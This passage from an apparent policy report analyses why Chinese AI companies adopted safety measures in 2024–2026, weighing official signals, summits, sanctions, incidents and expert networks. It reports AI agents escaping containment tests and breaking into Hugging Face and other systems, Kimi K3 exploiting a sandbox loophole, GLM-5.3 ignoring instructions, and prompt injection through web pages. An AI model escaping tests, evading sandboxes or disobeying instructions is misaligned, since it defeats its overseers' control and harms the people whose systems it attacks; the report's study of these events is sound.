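The dates also don't support this explanation. MiniMax joined the Seoul Commitments almost a year before its listing, and Zhipu signed them 20 months before its own. A company might sign early to build a reputation for a future share sale, but neither company published a safety framework soon after the January listings. Seven months after listing, Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, but the model's test results gave it a more immediate reason to do so.

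Shareholders may even encourage a different kind of safety statement. Zhipu's message in August was partly an advertisement, because calling a model too dangerous to release immediately implies that it is very capable. On the same day, the company launched a site listing the flaws its models had found and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. An investor could reasonably have read the announcement as good news about the product.

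### What the Entity List changed for Zhipu

The United States added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul Commitments. American suppliers need a licence to send controlled technology to a company on the list. Being on it made Zhipu a riskier investment and a more awkward supplier for American businesses, but it didn't ban people from buying Zhipu's shares, and the company went public in Hong Kong a year later.

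Signing a Western safety pledge did not protect Zhipu from American sanctions. The US government was concerned about military uses of AI, not whether Zhipu tested its models properly. The Future of Life Institute notes that Zhipu denies American allegations of military ties. If Zhipu's managers had signed at Seoul partly to improve relations with Washington, they had little reason to try again.

Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 and later announced the GLM-5.3 delay in English as well as Chinese. This counts against the idea that American money and suppliers were the main reason for Zhipu's safety statements, because those statements should then have become rarer after January 2025. Other foreign influences may still have mattered, since Zhipu still wanted developers abroad to use its models.

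The sanctions may also have made safety work harder. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that during visits to Chinese laboratories and a Shanghai AI conference in 2026, several people argued that American limits on computing power leave developers with fewer resources for testing. This argument suits Chinese companies, which want the restrictions to end. But testing uses computing power, and a company short of chips would probably rather use them to train its next model.

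### How the AI Safety Index graded Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute's index gives Chinese companies a direct foreign assessment of their safety practices. Zhipu and DeepSeek received lower overall grades in July 2026 than in December 2025, while Alibaba's stayed the same:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | No |
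| DeepSeek | D | F | No |

Some American companies' grades also fell, with OpenAI dropping from C+ to C and Elon Musk's xAI from D to F. All three Chinese companies failed the section on existential safety, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral. That section assesses plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The July grades predate the measures at Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance.

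Zhipu's overall grade fell even though it answered the survey. If companies answer surveys mainly to improve their ratings, that result gives Alibaba and DeepSeek little reason to start answering them.

The institute told all three companies to publish a full safety framework and describe how they govern safety decisions. DeepSeek did some of this five months later, with a policy that included red lines and an ethics committee. But the institute had given the same advice to Mistral, and TC260's Framework 3.0 came out between the failing grade and DeepSeek's policy. The index may have added to the pressure, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences.

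The reviewers wrote of each Chinese company that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They also called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious risks entirely to government guidance. The institute had given the panel background on Chinese laws and voluntary standards so that reviewers wouldn't judge the companies only by American and European norms.

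Asia Society similarly found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Together these assessments support the domestic-signal explanation for ordinary safety work. But the index relies on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that sends detailed test results to CAICT but publishes nothing would look passive to the reviewers, even if it had done serious work.

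### Do foreign customers reward caution?

Government ratings could matter more to business than the index does, because they can affect whether customers are allowed to use a model. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

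Chinese companies that want users in the United States have a reason to show restraint. Beijing also wants more oversight of the models they release openly or license abroad. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Safety measures could help a company with both governments, so it is hard to tell which one the company has in mind.

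Chinese companies also face ratings at home. On 12 August, two days before Zhipu's announcement, Concordia AI reported that its risk scores for leading models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Zhipu must have planned its launch before then, but it would have known that independent testers in China and abroad were examining models like GLM-5.3.

But foreign customers don't always want more caution. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.

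## What did Chinese firms say when American labs called for a slowdown in September 2026?

Of the nine companies, only Huawei is known to have responded publicly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking the AI industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him within hours, and by 14 September China's foreign ministry had criticised the essay. Within three days, Chinese companies had heard nearly opposite messages from leading American labs and their own government. This episode separates international influence from Beijing's better than any other since 2023, though not completely.

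### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

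He didn't ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

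Coordination among companies in democratic countries excluded Chinese companies, and any global agreement would have reached them through their government. At the Seoul summit, by contrast, the organisers had approached Chinese companies directly with a text ready to sign. Outside evaluation was the only measure a company like Zhipu could have adopted by itself, and no Chinese company is known to have offered outside evaluators that kind of access.

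Amodei also wanted to keep China behind in AI. He warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

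### How the week unfolded

Two days before the essay, *Global Times*, a Party-owned tabloid, reported extinction warnings as ordinary foreign news. It relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026).

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind had joined them by that night. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. On Sunday Donald Trump also played down the calls, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

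On Monday a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times* ran a report the same day in which three Chinese researchers criticised Amodei. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

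The newspaper's tone got harsher during the week. On Wednesday, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. By Friday the newspaper had concluded that the real motive was market dominance, pointing out that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share sale and had signed enormous contracts for computing power.

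Guo's reply did not deny that AI was dangerous. The same day, TC260 published its Framework 3.0, which warns about AI that improves itself, the trend that had alarmed Amodei. Chinese officials objected to Amodei's motives and proposed solution but agreed with much of his assessment of the danger.

The change in *Global Times* coverage between 10 and 14 September suggests that the chip controls caused more offence than the warning did. The comparison is rough, because editors may treat the fears of a few researchers differently from a chief executive's policy proposal.

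Americans were also divided, so a Chinese manager looking abroad for an example could have followed either Altman and Musk or Trump and Huang.

### What Eric Xu argued

Huawei held its annual Connect conference in Shanghai that week, and Xu, its rotating chairman, took reporters' questions there on 17 September. Reuters quotes his reasoning step by step:

- American model providers have massive computing power, so maybe only they know how advanced their models are.
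- Maybe they can perceive a type of risk that AI companies in China cannot.
- Chinese providers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too.
- Developers need a balance between driving AI forward and managing its risks.

Xu hedged everything except the call for balance, but some newspapers made him sound more certain. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the *New York Post* reported him as saying Chinese researchers must move faster.

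The argument has some basis, because researchers can study deception or sabotage only in models capable of them. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the *Wall Street Journal* that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster.

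But Chinese developers could already see some of these risks in their own models. A month earlier, Zhipu had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. It also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that describes agents' behaviour as "untrustworthy". So Xu's premise may hold for the most extreme risks, but it doesn't justify waiting to look for the others.

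Huawei has a commercial interest in faster development because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models. But Xu said the same day that Huawei could not produce enough to meet Chinese demand, so his argument was probably more useful for justifying the expansion of chip production than for attracting customers. He said that expansion was under way, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI危機丨華為* (2026).

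American chip controls both help and hurt Huawei. Reuters attributes Huawei's large role in China's $50 billion AI chip market directly to the restrictions on Nvidia. But the limits on chipmaking equipment, which Amodei also supported, presumably make it harder for Huawei to expand. A company that only buys chips would have had a simpler reason to dislike the essay.

Xu did not use the ministry's language or accuse anyone of fearmongering or containment. He said that all entrepreneurs wanted China and the United States to live in peace and both governments to stay out of the market. Huawei had little to gain abroad by being polite, since it had no plans for a full overseas expansion while it couldn't supply customers at home. He seems to have reached his conclusion on his own.

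### Which companies stayed silent

Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have made no known public reply. News coverage of the Chinese reaction quotes nobody speaking for DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance. One of these six firms may still have commented in an interview or a Chinese-language post that attracted little attention.

In its three reports that week, *Global Times* quoted at least ten Chinese analysts, many from universities and research institutes, but no one from an AI company. The paper was an obvious place for companies to support the government, so if officials had wanted them to join the criticism, some would probably have appeared there in similar words. Their absence is evidence against the version of the domestic-signal explanation in which Beijing requires companies to speak.

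The companies' apparent silence fits better with the idea that they avoid contradicting Beijing. If foreign influence had been stronger, at least one company with users abroad might have welcomed part of Amodei's plan, such as the outside evaluators. On the day Xu spoke, the American congressman Ro Khanna asked Chinese laboratories to help pace frontier AI development, but none is known to have answered him either.

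Companies also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to reuse what American laboratories learn about alignment and security. A company with that strategy benefits if its American competitors slow down and do more safety research, so it has no reason to discourage them or to promise the same.

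Replying in public would also have been awkward for Chinese companies, because Amodei had asked for stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. A Chinese company that replied could have expected questions about how it trained its own models.

### What a DeepSeek researcher wrote

The day after the essay, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a post on his personal blog that was much angrier than anything from a company. Liu works on kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations efficiently on chips. In the post, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he imagined two futures: communism, or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions.

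He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the technology. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI away.

Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months to a year, and he described his industry as being in a cruel arms race. But he thought holding back would be pointless, since other companies would end his career anyway. Amodei also describes commercial competition as a source of danger, but he concludes that companies should coordinate. Liu's main fear was that a few American companies would have too much power, so a slowdown led by Anthropic would not have reassured him.

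The post went viral, and sympathetic articles followed in prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned *Yicai*. Zhang reports that by 18 September DeepSeek had neither supported its researcher nor asked him to take the post down. The company may have agreed with him, or it may just have thought removing a popular post would cause more trouble than leaving it up. Either way, the post isn't a safety statement by DeepSeek.

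The post gives some idea of which opinions are risky to publish in China. Liu stopped describing communism because he worried that censors would block the post, but he showed no such caution about Anthropic. Attacking an American laboratory that week carried very little risk for a Chinese writer, so such attacks are poor evidence of what people in the industry would say about AI risk if all opinions were equally safe to publish.

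But Zhang thinks the anger is real. She argues that Chinese technologists used to believe they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, and are now concluding that the Americans are acting out of hostility to China. If she is right, the essay may have weakened one of the ways Western safety practices reach Chinese companies. Engineers are less likely to openly copy a policy from people they think want to shut them out.

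### Did companies need Beijing to tell them to object?

Even a Chinese AI company with no interest in pleasing the government would have had good reason to reject Amodei's plan. He wanted to cut off the supply of chips that Chinese companies need, and an agreement to slow down might have kept them behind American labs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and the same logic applies to its companies.

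This weakens the episode as a test. Companies' silence and Xu's preference for speed could come from obedience, self-interest or both. Telling these motives apart would require a Western laboratory to ask for a slowdown without asking for chip controls, and to invite Chinese companies to take part on equal terms. Amodei did not do this in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which again proposed coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

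Support for a slowdown from Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind did not lead any large Chinese AI company to endorse one publicly. Chinese companies may copy how Western laboratories test and release models, but they did not follow their lead on the pace of development.

### The Hong Kong forum in December

Chinese advisers were still rejecting a slowdown almost three months later, at a forum on 2 December at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore co-hosted (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). By then, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed internal development. In September, one of the experts in *Global Times* had predicted that no company would do so.

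Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". But he also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Amodei's November proposals included a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, so the two men were worried about some of the same systems.

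Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But he also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, a concern similar to the one behind the Western safety frameworks.

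Press accounts of the forum name only advisers and academics, and nobody from an AI company. Their comments are good evidence that the official position had barely moved since September, but they don't show whether companies shared it.

### Did safety work continue?

It was mostly officials, state media and commentators whose language hardened that autumn. Companies said little about the slowdown and went on announcing safety measures:

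| Company | Known public reply to the slowdown call | Later safety measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Speed up, but balance development and risk | Joined an industry convention on agents in November |
| DeepSeek | None from the company | Policy on releasing weights, 3 December |
| Moonshot | None | Removed hacking material from a model's training, October |
| MiniMax | None | Promised safety evaluations before releasing M4's weights, 3 December |
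| ByteDance | None | New safety department, 13 October |
| Alibaba | None | Joined the same convention on agents |
| Zhipu | None | None known since it delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August |

These measures vary in strength, and Moonshot may have started its work before September. But the quarrel didn't make companies drop or hide such work. DeepSeek and MiniMax announced their measures the day after Gao said that development was paramount.

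In the same week as Guo's reply, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents.

Companies could take these measures, such as delaying a model's weights for two weeks, and still reject a slowdown, because the measures affect what a company releases, not how fast it builds. Some company leaders were openly pursuing what Amodei wanted to limit. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports.

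The companies' public reaction in September would probably have led observers to expect less safety work than the companies later announced. A company could hardly comment on the slowdown without taking sides on chip controls and the American lead. DeepSeek could describe agents as untrustworthy in a technical paper without that difficulty, so the description is better evidence of what its researchers worry about than the company's silence on Amodei's essay.

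## Could coincidence or a shared cause explain the pattern?

Coincidence could explain much of the timing. Official signals came so often that a company statement made on a random day would more likely than not fall within three months of one. Beijing and the companies may also have been reacting to the same things, such as more capable models, well-publicised accidents and the advice of a small group of scientists.

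### How often would a random statement follow a signal?

As a baseline, the table shows how many of the 1,162 days from 1 October 2023 to 5 December 2026 fell shortly after a main official signal or a summit, counting overlapping days once. The eight main official signals, from Xi's governance initiative to TC260's Framework 3.0, came on 18 October 2023, 18 July and 9 September 2024, 25 April and 15 September 2025, and 30 January, 17 July and 14 September 2026. The four summits opened on 1 November 2023, 21 May 2024, 10 February 2025 and 16 February 2026.

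| Events | Days within 90 days after one | Days within 30 days after one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight official signals | 644 (55%) | 240 (21%) |
| Four summits | 360 (31%) | 120 (10%) |

More than half of the 360 days that followed a summit also followed an official signal. Only 14% of the whole period followed a summit but not a signal, so there was little time in which a statement could be linked to a summit alone.

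The result also depends on what counts as a signal. The warning about AI competition at Davos on 21 January 2025 could also count, as could Premier Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Concordia AI reports that Li argued in the speech that humanity should always control AI. Adding these two events raises the 90-day share from 55% to 68%.

Ten of the best-documented company actions compare with the baseline as follows.

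| Date | Action | Days since the last of the eight signals | Days until the next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhipu's chief executive signs the red-lines statement | About 150 | About 70 |
| 21 May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul Commitments | 216 | 0 |
| 24 December 2024 | 17 companies sign the Chinese pledge | 106 | 48 |
| 7 February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul list | 151 | 3 |
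| 17 September 2025 | DeepSeek's safety evaluation appears in *Nature* | 2 | 152 |
| 14 August 2026 | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights | 28 | None scheduled in the period |
| 13 October 2026 | ByteDance sets up its safety department | 29 | None scheduled in the period |
| 24 October 2026 | Moonshot announces its filtered model | 40 | None scheduled in the period |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax promises tests before releasing M4's weights | 80 | None scheduled in the period |
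| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its release policy | 80 | None scheduled in the period |

Six of the ten statements came within 90 days after an official signal. If companies had picked their dates at random, six or more would have done so about half the time. Three came within 30 days, and random dates would produce at least that many about a third of the time. Two of those three were close to the limit, at 28 and 29 days.

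DeepSeek's *Nature* paper appeared two days after Framework 2.0. This is the closest match in timing but the least meaningful, because the company had submitted the paper in February, seven months before the framework came out.

The five actions from 2026 also add little evidence. Xi's July speech and Framework 3.0 came less than 90 days apart, so anything a company did from 18 July to 5 December would have counted as following a signal.

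At least nine of the ten actions would have had to follow a signal within 90 days, or five within 30 days, for the probability of the pattern arising by chance to fall below one in twenty. Even these thresholds are too low, because they assume the actions were independent. Companies watch each other, and two of the ten actions fell on the same day. With so few statements, the dates can rule out a claimed cause that came after the statement, but they can't establish that an earlier event was the cause.

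### What if companies act before the event?

None of the ten actions came in the 90 days after a summit, though about three would be expected there by chance. The summits may still have had an effect, because their dates were known in advance and the Seoul and Paris organisers wanted signatures by the time the meetings opened. Counting only actions in the days afterwards leaves out Zhipu's signature at Seoul and the two signatures that came three days before Paris.

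If the test instead covers the 90 days up to and including each opening day, the first four actions in the table fall within those periods. Four or more would fall there by chance about a quarter of the time, so this result is suggestive at best.

Companies can anticipate domestic signals too. TC260's framework comes out every September, and companies that help write standards see drafts earlier. Zhipu's delay came 28 days after Xi's speech and 31 days before Framework 3.0, so it could have been a response to the speech or preparation for the framework. The dates alone can't show which, or rule out that Zhipu was thinking only about its model.

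### Did companies speak up because their models became dangerous?

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of 18 leading models. None had crossed the study's early-warning line for cyber offence. Chinese companies had little reason at the time to withhold a model because of its hacking skills, and none of the nine companies is known to have done so.

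Thirteen months later, Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for exactly that reason. Later testing by Irregular, an outside AI security research firm, supported Zhipu's concern. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions.

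The order in which companies acted also fits this explanation. In April 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that two closed American models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. American companies restricted such models first, and Zhipu, which had the strongest open model for hacking, followed in August.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives a longer view, and is less favourable to the idea. The monitor tests models from 15 developers for dangerous abilities and for safeguards, and combines the results into risk indices. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports how much the highest index in each area rose in the year to the third quarter of 2025:

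- Loss of control: 50%
- Biological risks: 38%
- Cyber offence: 31%
- Chemical risks: 17%

Loss of control was the fastest-growing risk in 2025, but the restrictions came a year later and mostly concerned hacking, so companies do not seem to have spoken about whichever risk was growing fastest. Percentage growth may be the wrong measure, though, because a large increase from a low level can still leave a model harmless. Hacking is also easier to demonstrate. A company that sees its model break into a test system has a specific problem to fix, whereas poor results on an honesty test are harder to interpret.

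The differences between companies don't fit this explanation well either. In cyber offence, biology and chemistry, the risk indices for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose early and then fell. Tencent's biology index rose steeply, but the company isn't known to have made any prominent statement about biological risks.

The capability explanation fits DeepSeek least well. In November 2026, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its latest model and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. A week later, DeepSeek still published the most detailed policy of any Chinese company. It may have been preparing for a stronger model, but its existing model gave it less reason to act than Zhipu's model gave Zhipu.

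The same tests did find weak safeguards. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's protections. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but downloaded weights come without those guardrails. So a company can have good reason to be careful about open release even when its model isn't the most capable.

Advances in AI capability could also have influenced officials. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and became more proactive as those models approached the frontier. American models had an influence too. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the minister of state security named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's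 GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

If Lu is right, official warnings and company restrictions would both have become more common in 2026 even if neither had influenced the other. But capability can't explain the earlier signatures, because Chinese models were much weaker in 2024, when Zhipu signed at Seoul and 17 companies signed at home.

### Did accidents and scares prompt the statements?

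The clearest Chinese example is the agent program OpenClaw. MIIT issued an early warning in February, and in mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data, as Concordia AI reports. A week later the Ministry of State Security published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

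At about the same time, cybersecurity firms responded by publishing instructions for using the program safely, and researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework. Their customers were already installing an agent, so they could see that agents were a problem without a Party document or a foreign summit.

But OpenClaw mostly explains statements about practical security. The warnings covered leaked data, malicious plugins and misunderstood instructions, with little about AI escaping human control. The scare also came too late to explain the industry alliance's February pledge on agents.

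A second series of incidents came closer to loss of control. In July and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot reached the live internet during tests meant to contain them, and three of the four attacked other companies' systems, according to Last Week in AI. On 16 July, one day before Xi's speech, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Xi's staff had surely written most of the speech by then, so the disclosure probably didn't prompt his warning about loss of control.

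It may well have influenced Framework 3.0, which came out two months later and describes models breaking out of a test environment into real systems. The same events would have given companies a reason to be more careful. Moonshot had its own incident that summer, before it announced its filtered model in October. It never publicly connected the two, and the timing would fit equally well if it had been responding to the draft export controls or to foreign tests of Kimi K3.

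Incidents are therefore a plausible shared cause of the pattern in the second half of 2026. They explain less well why companies chose particular terms and procedures, such as red lines, which Chinese and foreign scientists had been discussing since at least March 2024.

### Who are the scientists in the middle?

A few Chinese experts advise the state, take part in foreign discussions of AI risk and know people at the companies. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi sent him a public letter of praise. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhou Bowen heads Shanghai AI Laboratory. Brian Tse's Concordia AI tests models and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts.

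They have mainly met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in October 2023. According to Sheehan, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists attended the first and signed a joint statement on reducing severe risks. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red-lines statement that Zhipu's chief executive signed. At the fourth, in Shanghai in July 2025, a StepFun co-founder signed a statement alongside Yao, Xue and Tse. The signatories said some existing AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. Earlier statements had mostly treated such risks as future problems.

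The group has kept up its foreign ties. Yao, Xue, Zhou and Tse sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on safety research that followed a meeting in May 2026. Yao and another Tsinghua scientist had also been senior advisers to the expert report that Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

The same people appear to have been involved in both the summits and Chinese policy. If they influenced both, a company's statement could resemble a foreign text and an official Chinese one even if the company copied neither.

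Some scepticism about the scientists' motives is reasonable. Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of technical visionaries. But it also credits Zhou with backing his stated concerns with money, because Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

### How the scientists got a national association

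The group's biggest institutional success was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris summit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstruct its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several of them said so on a panel in Beijing in June 2024, responding to comments by the American researcher Max Tegmark. A month later, the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety made the idea look politically safer. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute, and some set up websites claiming to represent it.

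The resulting network spared the government from choosing a winner. When Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025, it had no apparent budget or dedicated staff, its listed address was at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. According to Concordia AI, an official at China's main economic planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that the government had supported the network's creation.

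The association looks more like a body for talking to foreigners than one for supervising companies, since it doesn't test models or issue rules. Geopolitechs expected another organisation, which China proposed in July 2025, to take over as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The association's influence on companies more likely comes from its members, especially CAICT, which runs the companies' pledge, and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

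### Following red lines from Beijing to DeepSeek

The idea of red lines offers the best trace of a route from foreign dialogue to a company:

1. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI development at their Beijing meeting.
2. In February 2025 the new association called for a scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds.
3. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk.
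4. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that uses red lines and refers to categories from that framework.

These steps share participants as well as wording. Yao and Xue signed the 2024 statement and helped build the association. Concordia AI co-wrote the 2025 framework, and DeepSeek then hired Concordia AI to test its model.

State bodies played a mostly minor role. MIIT's think tank left red lines out of the companies' December 2024 pledge, so DeepSeek got the idea elsewhere. The association had government support, but a company could have picked up the laboratory's framework without reading anything from a ministry.

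It is harder to prove that the association's experts influenced official wording. Singer and colleagues suggest they may have influenced the Politburo's April 2025 study session, where Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the Third Plenum decision had used similar words about biological hazards nine months earlier, so Chinese officials may have simply applied their usual language for disasters to AI. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the April session, also wasn't known as part of the safety group, although three months later he publicly warned that self-improving AI could exceed human control.

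Xue chaired the committee that put the phrase "human control" into China's ethical norms in 2021, two years before the dialogues began, so the dialogues can't have introduced the idea. It may still have come from abroad, because Xue and his colleagues knew foreign research.

The evidence is better for the standards bodies. In March 2026 TC260 made Zhou chairman of its new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. Earlier, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory had explained Framework 2.0 on the internet regulator's website, writing that its aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reports. The regulator's annual internet conference also released a report that warned of risks to "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences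 and a Cambridge scholar co-led the report.

These positions let scientists put ideas into official documents but don't let them decide what companies must do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a Chinese system in which the people who know most about testing models often lack authority over policy.

### Do companies help write the signals they follow?

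Companies can also influence the state, as Alibaba's and Huawei's contributions to Framework 2.0 suggest. Geopolitechs explains that TC260 had already collected comments from across the AI community for its first framework because it wanted the industry to accept the result.

During the OpenClaw scare, for example, the industry alliance collected best practices from cloud providers while TC260 was writing its guide to using the program safely. A provider that later followed the guide could have been following its own advice.

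Companies have practical reasons to take part. Alibaba would probably prefer a rule that describes what it already does to one that forces it to rebuild its systems. Companies can also use the process to keep a demanding rule out of the final text, but it is almost impossible for outsiders to tell who caused an omission. For example, the missing red lines in the December 2024 pledge could reflect the drafters' politics or the signatories' objections.

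Zhipu's delay came a month before Framework 3.0 warned about open models, so it might be an example of practice coming before policy. But TC260 had probably written most of the document by then, and Framework 2.0 had already discussed open-weight risks, so the delay may have confirmed the drafters' views more than it changed them.

### What evidence would separate these paths?

The most useful evidence would be drafts and the comments TC260 received on them, with dates and names, so that outsiders could see whether a phrase came from a laboratory, a ministry or Alibaba. Company records of when a safety project began would be almost as useful, because public announcements come at the end of the work. Knowing whether Moonshot began filtering its training data before or after its model reached the live internet in the summer of 2026 would directly test the incident explanation.

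Public evidence allows some comparisons. If capability matters most, a company should add restrictions when its own model improves, and companies with weaker models should wait. Zhipu fits this pattern, but DeepSeek doesn't. If incidents matter most, companies should respond at about the same time and address the fault that caused the incident. The response to OpenClaw fits this pattern, at least for ordinary security.

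A company influenced by the scientists should share their distinctive terms and have working relationships with them, and DeepSeek does both. Moonshot has no known role in the dialogues, yet it weakened its model's hacking skills, so companies evidently don't need the scientists' network to recognise a dangerous model. The network may matter more for what companies do next, such as which risks they test for and where they draw a red line.

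## What does each explanation imply for engaging Chinese companies?

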